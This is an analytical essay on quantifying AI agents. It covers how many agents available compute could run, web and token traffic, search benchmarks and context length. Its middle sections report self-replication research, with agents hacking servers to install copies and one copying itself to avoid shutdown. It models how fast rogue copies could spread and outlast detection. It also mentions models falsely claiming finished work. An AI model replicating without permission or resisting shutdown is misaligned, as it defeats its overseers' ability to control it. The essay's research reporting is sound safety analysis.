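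Speed and number aren't interchangeable. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could use 6% of its computing capacity to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. For a large backlog of separate tasks, these copies would be like 50 million people. On a single problem in which each step depends on the last, one copy could do as much thinking in a day as a person does in 50, but the other copies might add very little.

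In GDPval, reviewing a task's output took about 27% as long as doing the task. At that ratio, checking the output of 140 to 720 million full-time workers would take 38 to 194 million people working full time. The upper figure is nearly twice the number of American knowledge workers, so either most of the output would go unchecked or other agents would have to check it.

### Possible, running and useful agents

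All of these figures are for the number of agents that could run if every chip did nothing else. The number actually running is lower because companies also use chips to train models, recommend videos and answer short questions. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

Revenue gives a rough idea of how many agents customers might pay for. Li and Bye calculate that selling 20% of the capacity at current prices would bring in between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenues have been growing fivefold a year, and at that pace they would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At current prices, customers would then be buying only 4 to 8% of the total capacity, but that share could be much higher if prices keep falling.

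In May 2026, by contrast, Epoch thought a shortage of tokens was likely, particularly for agents with long contexts, because demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply. The two forecasts are compatible if use grows quickly while the price of each token falls, but they imply that very different shares of the possible agents will be running.

Some companies already run agents on a large scale. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch converts to about a million tokens of output per employee per day. At 35 tokens a second, one agent per employee would produce that much in about eight hours. But tokens are an unreliable way to count agents. On the model marketplace OpenRouter, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion, but the agents were mostly rereading text (Downing 2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens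 than humans as cached prompts explode*).

A running agent is useful only if somebody wants what it produces. The average agent in the freelancer study succeeded at 47.3% of its work, so even if such agents were always busy, someone would have to redo much of what they did. For example, if the world's chips could run 100 million agents, 20% of them were running and half of those did acceptable work, 10 million agents would be useful. Of these three quantities, only the number of possible agents has been estimated in detail, and it is the least informative about jobs.

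### Do copies count as separate workers?

A hundred million agents might all be copies of the same few models, while the same number of human workers would have different training, memories and habits. Whether each copy should count as a worker depends on the work.

Running more copies of an agent increases output proportionally when the tasks are unrelated, such as processing a million separate invoices. The gain is smaller on a single research problem because similar agents tend to try similar ideas.

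Copies are worth least when someone wants independent opinions. Suppose n reviewers each estimate the same quantity with equally large errors, and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ. Averaging their answers is then as accurate as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

fully independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent reviewers, and a million copies are worth five. A company that asks a thousand copies to approve a design may therefore be no safer than one that asks a handful of different people. A flaw in the model could also affect every copy on the same day, which rarely happens to a human workforce.

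Unlike people, copies of an AI agent can be given what other copies have learned directly. Epoch suggested in 2025 that if millions of digital workers learned from their experience and shared the results, they could accumulate knowledge much faster than people. When a developer gives every copy an improved set of weights, the copies become more productive and also more alike.

Copies of an agent are harder to count than employees. An agent may hand parts of a job to ten subagents, which together use far more memory than a single session. A data-centre operator would count eleven sessions, while the customer who asked for one report would probably count one worker. Sessions are also temporary, so an estimate of 30 million agents means 30 million sessions running at one moment. If each lasted an hour, the same chips would run 720 million sessions in a day, but these would provide the same total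 hours of work as 30 million sessions lasting all day.

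## Tests of whether agents can copy themselves

Tests of self-replication measure whether an agent can get a copy of itself running on a machine that nobody gave it permission to use, and keep it running there. They don't cover copies started by an operator, who can add ten agents by starting ten more instances, as cloud companies routinely do.

In ordinary work, it can be hard to tell permitted copying from dangerous copying. Software already starts extra copies of a service when traffic rises and removes them when it falls, and an agent could do that job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests in which agents balance the load on a running model, or work where an automatic process keeps shutting services down to save resources. Starting copies within a quota is part of the job, but the danger the paper describes comes from an agent that ignores the quota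 or an instruction not to spread.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, distinguish an agent's capability to replicate from its propensity to try. Nearly all the tests measure capability, because the researchers tell the agent to copy itself. There is less evidence on propensity. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which over half the tested models attempted it when they had access to a computer cluster and were under operational pressure. The two findings are compatible if models attempt to replicate only in situations that researchers have built.

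A full copy of an agent needs the model's weights, the program that runs the model in a loop, and the agent's instructions. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers, so an agent that copied only its program would still depend on those servers, and the developer could switch off both the original and the copy. Agents that use open-weight models don't face this obstacle, since anyone can download the weights.

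### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, divides replication into four abilities. An agent has to obtain its model's weights, install a copy on new computers, and acquire the money or computing power to run it. It also needs persistence, which means keeping the copy running and out of human control for a long time. The benchmark has 20 families of tasks, which agents attempt in isolated environments with simulated versions of outside services. (The institute's announcement puts the number of individual tasks at 65 in one place and 86 in another.)

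The headline score is pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

and a score of 50% requires p to be only about 6.7%. So an agent that fails a task 14 times out of 15 can still score 50%.

The institute tested seven models. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and making cryptocurrency payments. They failed completely at identity checks like those banks use, and struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights or to set up copies that would keep running. Some of the failures may not reflect a lack of ability, because models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, or identified the environment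 as simulated and refused to continue.

These scores are now old. Models' success rate on the AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. According to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the top five models in the third quarter of 2025 still did best at the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) and had trouble installing copies and keeping them running.

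The institute designed RepliBench mainly to rule out replication. A model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that can do them all might still fail at the whole job, because the probabilities of successive steps multiply. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at each of the four abilities completes all four in 41% of attempts (0.8⁴). If the job has 20 steps, an agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the job in 12% of attempts, and one that succeeds at each step 50% of the time completes it in about one in a million.

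The last figure is too low for a real agent, which may not need all 20 skills. One that takes over other people's computers doesn't have to pass an identity check or earn money. Multiplying the separate scores also treats the steps as independent. An agent that manages a hard early step is probably good at the later ones too, so its chance of completing the whole chain is higher than the product. On the other hand, each test starts from a clean state, while in a real chain the agent has to build on whatever it left behind at the previous step. The agent also gets ten attempts only where failure goes unnoticed. A clumsy attempt to get past a security system might alert someone and end the chain.

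### The Fudan experiments

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether agents could carry out the whole process of copying themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), they reported ten trials each with agents built on two open-weight models. The agent running Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct produced a separate working copy in nine trials, and the one running Meta's Llama3.1-70B-Instruct did so in five. In failed trials, one agent shut down its own model while trying to fix a suspected conflict between programs, and the Llama agent sometimes started a dummy program and treated it as the copy's model.

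A larger round of tests followed in March 2025, described in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). It covered 32 systems, again with ten trials each, and 11 of them copied themselves at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

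The main objection is that the researchers supplied most of what an agent would have to obtain for itself. In the first round, the weights and code were in the folder where the agent started, and the machine had enough chips to run two copies. The agent was instructed to replicate "as a running instance on the local device". The second round was somewhat harder because agents had to log in to the target device and install missing software, but its definition of replication still requires only a copy on a device the system "has access to". In RepliBench's terms, the experiments mostly tested one ability out of four. In one scenario an agent copied itself to avoid being shut down, but in the first round the researchers had added code to detect the shutdown signal and instruct the agent to replicate.

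The result still has some value despite the objection. Installing copies was one of the stages where the models tested by the UK institute struggled, and much weaker models often managed it in this test when everything else was in place.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate Fudan's work as weak evidence that agents can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't, and label the overall case "speculative". The disagreement seems smaller than these ratings suggest, because one project tested more of the replication process than the other. Uuk and colleagues also assessed only studies they had found by August 2025, so their rating excludes the stronger results that came later.

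### Agents that also have to break in

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade removed one of the largest advantages that agents had in the Fudan set-up by requiring them to break into the target server before they could install anything on it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The researchers' percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, but the last column here includes those runs.

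| Model directing the attempt | Working copies, refusals excluded | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open weights) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 33% | 27% |

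The first column of figures is the better guide to capability, since people can often find a way around refusals. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights and installed a copy of Qwen instead, so the 81% measures how well Opus 4.6 can spread another model.

The larger Qwen model's runs show the multiplication at work. It gained full control of the target in 64% of runs. In about 41% of those, the helper agent it started then found the model's files, and about 73% of those runs ended with a working copy:

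0.64 × 0.41 × 0.73 ≈ 19%.

When the researchers let successful copies go on to attack further targets, the success rate was 9% at the second target and 6% at the third. At those rates, three successes in a row on the first try would happen about once in a thousand times (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). But in a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B got through three targets in a row, on rented machines in different countries, in 2 hours 41 minutes and with no human help after the first instruction.

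All of the targets were easy. Each had one known type of weakness and no other defences, and the researchers had provided machines with suitable chips. But even an agent with a low success rate can be likely to succeed eventually, because it can try again. At 19% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 98.5%. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes this pattern in a simulated network, where individual attempts were prone to failure but copies kept returning to difficult targets until one succeeded.

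Some developers have nonetheless stopped treating replication as a reason to hold back a model. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy drops replication from the capabilities that trigger a stricter level of safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases.

### Copies on cheap devices

Anthropic's researchers have since studied whether AI models need powerful chips to copy themselves. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the sequence. It reached all eight devices in a simulated network in four out of five trials, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could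 soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, said on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target devices required no password. Kurtzer's criticism is fair, and Anthropic makes part of the same point. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" and notes that they treat the results as an upper bound.

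GLM-5.2 installed a model with only 8 billion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site. Since models of that size couldn't complete the sequence reliably, the copies probably couldn't have taken over GLM-5.2's task. This wouldn't count as self-replication under the Fudan definition, which requires a copy to have the same functions as the original.

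The researchers also bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters across them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work. If the model on the boxes were as good as GPT-5, it would take between three days and a month to do that work.

### How fast copies could multiply

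If every copy makes further copies at a steady rate, their number after time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the starting number and T is the doubling time. Twenty doublings turn one copy into 1,048,576. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days on household devices, and at three days the twenty doublings would take two months. The human population took 48 years to double from 4 to 8 billion, so twenty doublings at that pace would take 960 years.

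Palisade's chain took about 54 minutes per copy. If every attempt worked, the number of copies would double every 54 minutes, and one agent could become a million in 18 hours. If each copy made one 54-minute attempt after another and succeeded 6% of the time, the number of copies would grow by 6% per round and double every 12 rounds, so reaching a million would take about nine days. Either case would require a million badly protected servers with expensive chips, and owners who don't notice what the chips are doing.

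Growth on TV boxes would stop earlier because the hardware would run out. Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices, had over 2 million machines at its peak. At 15 boxes per copy, that is enough for about 133,000 copies, which a single copy would reach after 17 doublings. 华尔街见闻 puts the machines' combined computing power at about 40 H100 chips. By Epoch's estimate, OpenAI was using 12,000 times as much in 2025 just to serve its users.

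An agent that rents computers instead has to pay for them. A copy that costs more per day to run than it earns can't cover its own costs, let alone those of a second copy.

Detection can prevent growth altogether. If defenders remove copies after an average lifetime of L, the population grows only when

L > T / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × T.

If a population of copies would double every three days without losses, it grows only if copies survive for more than 4.3 days on average. If they last ten days on average, the population doubles every 5.3 days.

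### Better measures than human reproduction

The gap between 960 years and two months is real but not much use for judging risk, because human parents don't produce copies of themselves. A child starts without its parents' knowledge and, as ank pointed out, takes years to raise, while a copied agent can do on its first day whatever the original could. People also don't have children to get more work done. A closer human baseline would be a skilled administrator installing the same model on the same machine. The natural comparison for spread is ordinary malware, which copies itself without AI. Zhou and Freeman expect an AI version to be worse because it could work out how to use unfamiliar devices.

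The cost per working copy, including failed attempts, would be more informative. An agent with Opus 4.6's success rate needs an average of 1.2 attempts to make a working copy, compared with 5.3 at the larger Qwen model's rate and 17 at Opus 4's. The cost of hardware also depends on how the agent gets it, since fifteen TV boxes cost about $825 to buy but an agent that hijacks them pays nothing for them.

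The time an agent takes to make a working copy of itself limits how fast the number of copies can grow, and testers can measure that time in a laboratory. They would need to define "working". Palisade's main success rate counts any copy that answers a request, but growth depends on copies that can make further copies.

Survival time is the hardest of the three to measure and may matter most, because it determines whether the number of copies grows. Palisade stopped its chain after three copies, while the last one was still running. Uuk and colleagues point out that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to carry out responsibly. Survival is a clear case, since a realistic test would mean releasing a replicating agent onto the internet. Researchers could instead release one on a closed network with professional defenders and record how long each copy lasts.

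## Counting what agents do online

Agents already in use leave records that people can count. Website operators log requests, model providers log tokens, and investigators can compare how many actions an agent took with how many decisions a person made. Many headlines now put machines ahead of people in requests and tokens.

### Requests to websites

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. In June 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had passed people online "for the first time in the Internet's history", and attributed this to the growth of agents. Tyson (2026) reports in *'Bots have now passed human traffic online,' Cloudflare boss laments* that bots made 57.5% of requests. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) still put the automated share at more than half in late September.

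The 57.5% covers only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure. A person's browser also fetches the page's images, fonts and scripts, while many bots take the text and leave. Counting only HTML therefore gives bots more weight. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, a hostile but useful blog post, notes that the same Cloudflare dashboard showed about two-thirds of all requests coming from people. Both figures can be right. If people make 42.5% of page requests and two-thirds of all requests, each page a person opens must generate about 2.7 times as many requests as each page a bot opens:

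(2 × 57.5) / 42.5 ≈ 2.7

The "first time" claim is wrong even for HTML. Cloudflare (2025) reported that non-AI bots made half of the HTML requests in its traffic at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people did. In early June 2025 the gap reached 25 points, so people made at most 37.5% of the requests. Unless Cloudflare has changed how it classifies visitors, people had a larger share in June 2026 than a year earlier.

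Mixing the two measures makes the change look dramatic. In *bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026), FlowingData compared Prince's announcement with a share of 30% nine months before and wondered whether 90% would come next. But the 30%, which FlowingData had reported earlier in *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic*, was a share of all traffic. That share had hardly changed by 2026, when the dashboard showed one-third.

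Other companies count different things. Imperva, which sells protection against bots, includes requests from apps and between programs. Digital Applied (2026) gives Imperva's figure for the automated share of traffic in 2025 as 53%. HUMAN Security, a competitor, told MediaPost that about half the traffic it sees comes from machines (*Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*).

| Company | What it counts | Automated share |
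|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Requests for HTML, June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare | All requests, mid-2026 | About a third |
| Imperva | All web traffic, including apps, 2025 | 53% |
| HUMAN Security | Traffic on its customers' sites, 2025 | About 50% |

### How many of the bots are agents?

Cloudflare's *Bot vs. Human* page defines bot traffic as "any non-human Internet traffic". That includes search engines' crawlers, programs that check whether a site is still up, and scrapers that collect text for training AI models. Most of these follow fixed rules, with no model choosing the next action, so they aren't agents. However, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"*, Prince considers bot, crawler and agent to be more or less friendly names for the same thing.

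Some bots identify themselves. Cloudflare verifies them by checking that a request comes from an internet address the operator is known to use, or that it carries a cryptographic signature. Cloudflare has a separate category, signed agents, for software that an end user controls. For all other traffic, network operators have to infer what is visiting from clues such as request timing and details sent by the browser.

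These inferences can miss an agent's requests or attribute to it requests it didn't make. Akamai, another large network operator, warns that shopping agents imitate people closely, so some agents are probably counted as human. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports that Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, and Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed 3 to 6 million unrelated requests a day to it.

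Agents make up a small share of traffic where operators count them separately. HUMAN Security put the share at about 2% of the traffic it saw. In *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report*, the company also advertises that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold. If both figures describe the same traffic, agents started from about 0.03% of it.

Cloudflare's breakdown of crawler requests shows a similar pattern. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for AI training, and that crawlers with several purposes made over 36%. All other crawlers, including bots that only fetch pages to answer a user's question, made less than 12%. Activity by these question-answering bots had grown more than 15-fold during 2025, from a very low base.

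The operators don't agree on the recent trend either. Cloudflare describes agents as the fastest-growing part of its traffic. Akamai found that agent traffic fell in nearly every industry after the shopping week of late November 2025, even while requests from AI bots overall kept rising. The end of the holiday sales may explain some of the drop, since Akamai sees most agents in retail.

All of these companies sell products that become more attractive as bots multiply. Cloudflare offers site owners tools to block AI crawlers or charge them for access, and the others sell defences against unwanted bots. This gives the companies a reason to publicise the HTML share over the less striking share of all traffic. That incentive doesn't make their counts false, and nobody else can see as much of the web.

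Even a perfect count of agents' requests would be a poor guide to how many people use agents. In TechCrunch's *Online bot traffic will exceed human traffic by 2027, Cloudflare CEO says*, Prince gives the example of someone shopping for a camera, who might visit five websites where an agent would visit 1,000 times as many. If one shopper in a thousand used such an agent, it would make 5,000 visits and the other 999 shoppers would make 4,995 in total. Agents would then make more visits than people, even though 99.9% of shoppers still did their own browsing. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, Sandi Besen of IBM Research gives a smaller figure of around 20 searches for one question to a research agent. If each search meant one visit, agents would match people's visits only when a fifth of shoppers used them.

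### Tokens, and why agents use so many

The marketplace OpenRouter can count tokens across many companies' models. 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026) gives figures dated 10 August 2026, apparently for a single day, of 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people. Six months earlier, each group had used about half a trillion. The gap has since widened to 8.3-fold in the week of 23 November, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

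OpenRouter can't see who is using a model, so it classifies API keys, the codes that customers' software uses to get access, by how they are used. Seven signals, including how often a key is used to call tools and how quickly one request follows another, produce a score from 0 to 1. Keys that score 0.5 or more count as agents, those below 0.25 as human, and the rest as mixed. In October the typical gap between requests was 8.5 seconds for agent keys and 47 seconds for human ones. That contrast is partly built in, because the gap is one of the signals used to classify the keys. A person may also be watching every step of the activity on an "agent" key.

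The sample is also unusual. One of OpenRouter's founders estimates that it handles about 1% of the world's inference. Its customers are largely developers, and people who chat in ChatGPT's own app aren't in its data, so its figures probably exaggerate agents' share of the whole market.

The larger problem is what a token count measures. At every turn, an agent's program sends the model the whole history of the job again. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each turn adds 1,200. Over n turns, the model processes

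20,000n + 1,200 × n(n − 1)/2

tokens of input. For 112 turns, the average length of an agent's conversation on OpenRouter in October, that comes to 9.7 million. Yet the agent has only about 153,000 different tokens to read. The model has processed each of them 63 times on average, and because of the n² in the formula, a job with twice as many turns would need about three and a half times as many tokens.

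Caching greatly reduces the computation needed for most of this rereading. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that cached text made up just under 90% of agents' tokens in September, up from about 60% in January. Output, including the model's reasoning, made up around 1% of agents' tokens, compared with around 12% for keys used by people.

Applying those percentages to the August totals reverses the ranking. Models wrote about 73 billion tokens for agents (1% of 7.3 trillion) and 168 billion for people (12% of 1.4 trillion). The 1% is rough, and at 2% the two would be nearly equal. Still, agents may have produced less new text than people received, even though models processed about five times as many tokens for agents.

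Output isn't a fair measure of work either. An agent can start a long calculation with one short command, and a chatbot can write a page with little content. Spending may be a better guide, since customers presumably stop paying for work they don't value. A million typical agent tokens cost about $0.51 at Claude Sonnet 5's prices, but would cost $2.08 if the model had to process all of the input afresh. In OpenRouter's figures for November, agents account for 79% of tokens, 54% of spending and 21% of requests to models, so whether they appear to dominate AI use depends on the measure.

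### Actions per human decision

Counts of requests and tokens don't show how much a person directed the work. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second.

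Anthropic first announced thousands of requests *per second*, and corrected the mistake a day later. The corrected rate is still far higher than a person's. The freelancers timed on office jobs managed about 10 actions a minute, though a request and a freelancer's merged action aren't quite the same unit.

The number of requests per human decision does not reliably measure how much control people have over an agent. With 5,000 requests and five decisions, the agent would have made 1,000 requests per decision. If a fault had made it send every request twice, the ratio would double, but people would have no less control. The ratio also depends on what counts as a decision. Someone who approves a whole plan makes one decision, while someone who approves its ten parts separately makes ten, though both may have thought about it equally hard.

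The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. If it were a share of 5,000 requests, people would have made 500 to 1,000 of them by hand, which sounds like much more than stepping in at a few decision points. The figure is more likely a judgment about effort, and Anthropic didn't explain how it was reached.

Some security researchers doubted the account more broadly, complaining that Anthropic had published no technical evidence they could check. Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that it was hard to believe attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, so some of those thousands of requests achieved nothing. The claim of autonomy became easier to believe a few months later, when Opus 4.6 often completed Palisade's replication test, although Palisade's targets were easy.

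### The same job in different counts

The camera example can be worked through with invented numbers, assuming that three methods produce equally good recommendations. A person opens 20 pages, and the browser fetches 60 extra files for each. One agent reads 60 pages as plain text, one per turn. Another agent reads the same 60 pages, ten per turn. Both agents start with 10,000 tokens of instructions, each page adds 2,000 tokens, and a final turn produces the answer.

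| Who does the job | HTML requests | All web requests | Tokens processed | Finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a browser | 20 | 1,220 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent, one page per turn | 60 | 60 | 4.3 million | 1 |
| Agent, ten pages per turn | 60 | 60 | 490,000 | 1 |

An agent makes three times as many HTML requests as the person, but the person makes 20 times as many requests in total. The first agent uses almost nine times as many tokens as the second to read the same pages. If work were measured in tokens, a developer who made the first agent as efficient as the second would appear to have cut the amount of work AI does by nearly 90%.

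Requests and tokens are good measures of the load on equipment. A publisher paying for bandwidth should care about requests, and a company estimating how many agents its chips can run needs to know about tokens and caches. Finished tasks are the best of these counts for measuring effects on the world, because only the number of finished tasks stays the same when an agent takes more steps to reach the same result.

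Finished tasks differ in importance, though, and recommending a camera matters less than buying a thousand of them. It would help to count separately the tasks in which an agent changed something outside its own session, for example by making a payment, sending a message or deleting a record. HUMAN Security saw agents in 2025 mostly looking up products and prices, and expects them to start logging in to people's accounts. A purchase may take fewer requests than the search that led to it, so this shift could greatly increase the changes agents make while barely changing the traffic figures. Network operators see requests but usually not their results. The shops, banks and software companies whose records the agents change could count these changes much more directly.

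## How much information agents can find, read and use

How much information an agent can use depends on what its model learned in training, what the agent can find while it works, how much text the model can take in at once, and which private records the agent is allowed to open.

An agent can use knowledge from its training instantly, but that knowledge goes out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives 18 May as the end of its training knowledge, so its knowledge was already six months out of date at release. The model still knows a great deal, and only Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher for factual knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Comparing such scores with a person's memory wouldn't be very informative, because few jobs forbid people to look things up, and what an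 agent can find usually matters more than what it remembers.

### BrowseComp

In spring 2025 OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), each question writer started with the answer (a person, place or thing) and picked properties that together fitted nothing else. One question asks for a short-lived TV series of the 1990s that starred an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement. A person may have to check hundreds of casts to find the series, but can confirm a proposed title in minutes.

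InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search* (2025) describes how the benchmark's question writers checked that their questions were difficult. They confirmed that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent couldn't solve a question, and that the answer didn't appear on the first page of results for five different Google searches. They also aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes.

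To get a human baseline, OpenAI had trainers who hadn't written the questions attempt 1,255 of them. They had up to two hours per question and no assistance, AiNews reports. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, they solved 29.2%, but only 86.4% of those solutions matched the official answer. People therefore got about

0.292 × 0.864 ≈ 25%

of the questions right. Deep Research scored 51.5%, so an agent was already well ahead of people when the benchmark came out.

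Other models did much worse. GPT-4o scored close to zero even with web access, while o1 scored nearly 10% without it, so reasoning and memory helped more than access to a web that the model couldn't search well. These scores are low partly because the question writers picked questions that these models failed. The writers also wanted questions that people would find hard, which partly explains the low human score.

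Allabadi and colleagues tested three more systems on 60 of the questions, one from Anthropic, one from Google and an open-source agent. All three scored zero. The open-source agent wrote a single search query, opened the top result and answered from that page. When the researchers changed it to break each question into smaller ones and keep searching, it got six questions (10%) right. The sample is small, but the agent could search the same web both times, and only its way of searching had changed.

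Scores have since risen to around 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. In August, OpenRouter tested four models with different search providers and limits on searching. Its best combination, Opus 5 with Perplexity's search, scored 89.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 86.2% to 91.3%. That interval is wider than the gap between first and fourth place in OpenAI's results, so the order of those results means little. Some of the remaining failures may be due to errors in the test, since OpenAI removed 21 questions with ambiguous or incorrect answers before release and could easily have missed others.

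The agents may have had much larger budgets than the people. Opus 5 could use up to 10 million tokens, according to Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of BrowseComp results. Adults read English at about 238 words a minute, so a person reading non-stop for two hours would read about 28,600 words, or 38,000 tokens. The agent's budget is about 260 times as large, although it uses many of its tokens to reread the same text. But at Opus 5's price of $5 per million input tokens, 10 million would cost about $50 before any discount for caching, the same as two hours of a person's time at $25 an hour. A bigger budget therefore probably doesn't explain most of the agent's lead.

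### What BrowseComp leaves out

OpenAI compares its BrowseComp benchmark to programming contests, which are an incomplete but useful test of coding agents. Every BrowseComp question has an answer, and the searcher knows it. Someone checking whether an invention already exists doesn't know whether there is anything to find. If the search turns up nothing, they have to decide whether the invention is new or the search was poor.

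BrowseComp's answers are short, undisputed and unlikely to change, so the benchmark excludes questions like which of three suppliers is most reliable, where sources conflict and the answer may be different next year. An agent that can find an obscure TV series might still give too much weight to a supplier's own press releases.

Agents that can make many attempts also have an advantage when answers are easy to check. Combining several attempts improved Deep Research's results by up to 25%. The best method was to pick one of the answers, which suggests that the model could often recognise a correct one. But Weights & Biases also notes that models with web access were often highly confident in wrong answers.

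The benchmark's age is another problem. OpenAI published the questions in 2025, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026. Developers can filter the questions out of their training data, but articles that discuss them may still end up in that data or in search results. It isn't clear how much this has raised scores.

### Reading a million tokens

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Several leading models have windows of about a million tokens, or 750,000 words. A person would need

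750,000 / 238 ≈ 3,150 minutes,

or about 52 hours, to read that much. This is more than a full working week without a break, while a model can take in the text in a single request.

Using GPT-6.2 Astra to read a long text also costs much less than paying a person to read it. The model accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input and reserves the rest of its context window for the answer. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens but doubles that price for the whole input when it exceeds 272,000 tokens, so a full input costs about $14.75. Paying a person $25 an hour to read the same text would cost about $1,200.

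A model that accepts a million tokens can't necessarily use them all. In MRCR v2, a common test of this, the model must retrieve the right item from several similar ones hidden in a very long text. AIGazine reports that in late 2025, GPT-5.1's performance began to decline beyond 64,000 tokens, while GPT-5.2's held steady up to 256,000. The table shows results on the version with eight hidden items. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro come from another AIGazine article, and the others from OpenAI.

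| Model | At 256,000 tokens | 256,000–512,000 | 512,000–1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45% | – | 25% (at 1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92–93% | – | 76–78% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100% | 96.3% |

The second article puts GPT-5.2 at 64% at 256,000 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the first. The two may have used different settings, so small differences between tests don't mean much. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 both accepted a million tokens in early 2026, but Opus scored three times as high at that length, a gap too large to dismiss as a difference in settings.

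One way to define a model's usable length is the longest input on which it still scores at least 90%. By that standard, Opus 4.6 could use about a quarter of its context window, GPT-5.6 Sol about half, and GPT-6 Astra nearly all. Lowering the threshold to 75% would raise Opus 4.6's usable length to its full window of a million tokens.

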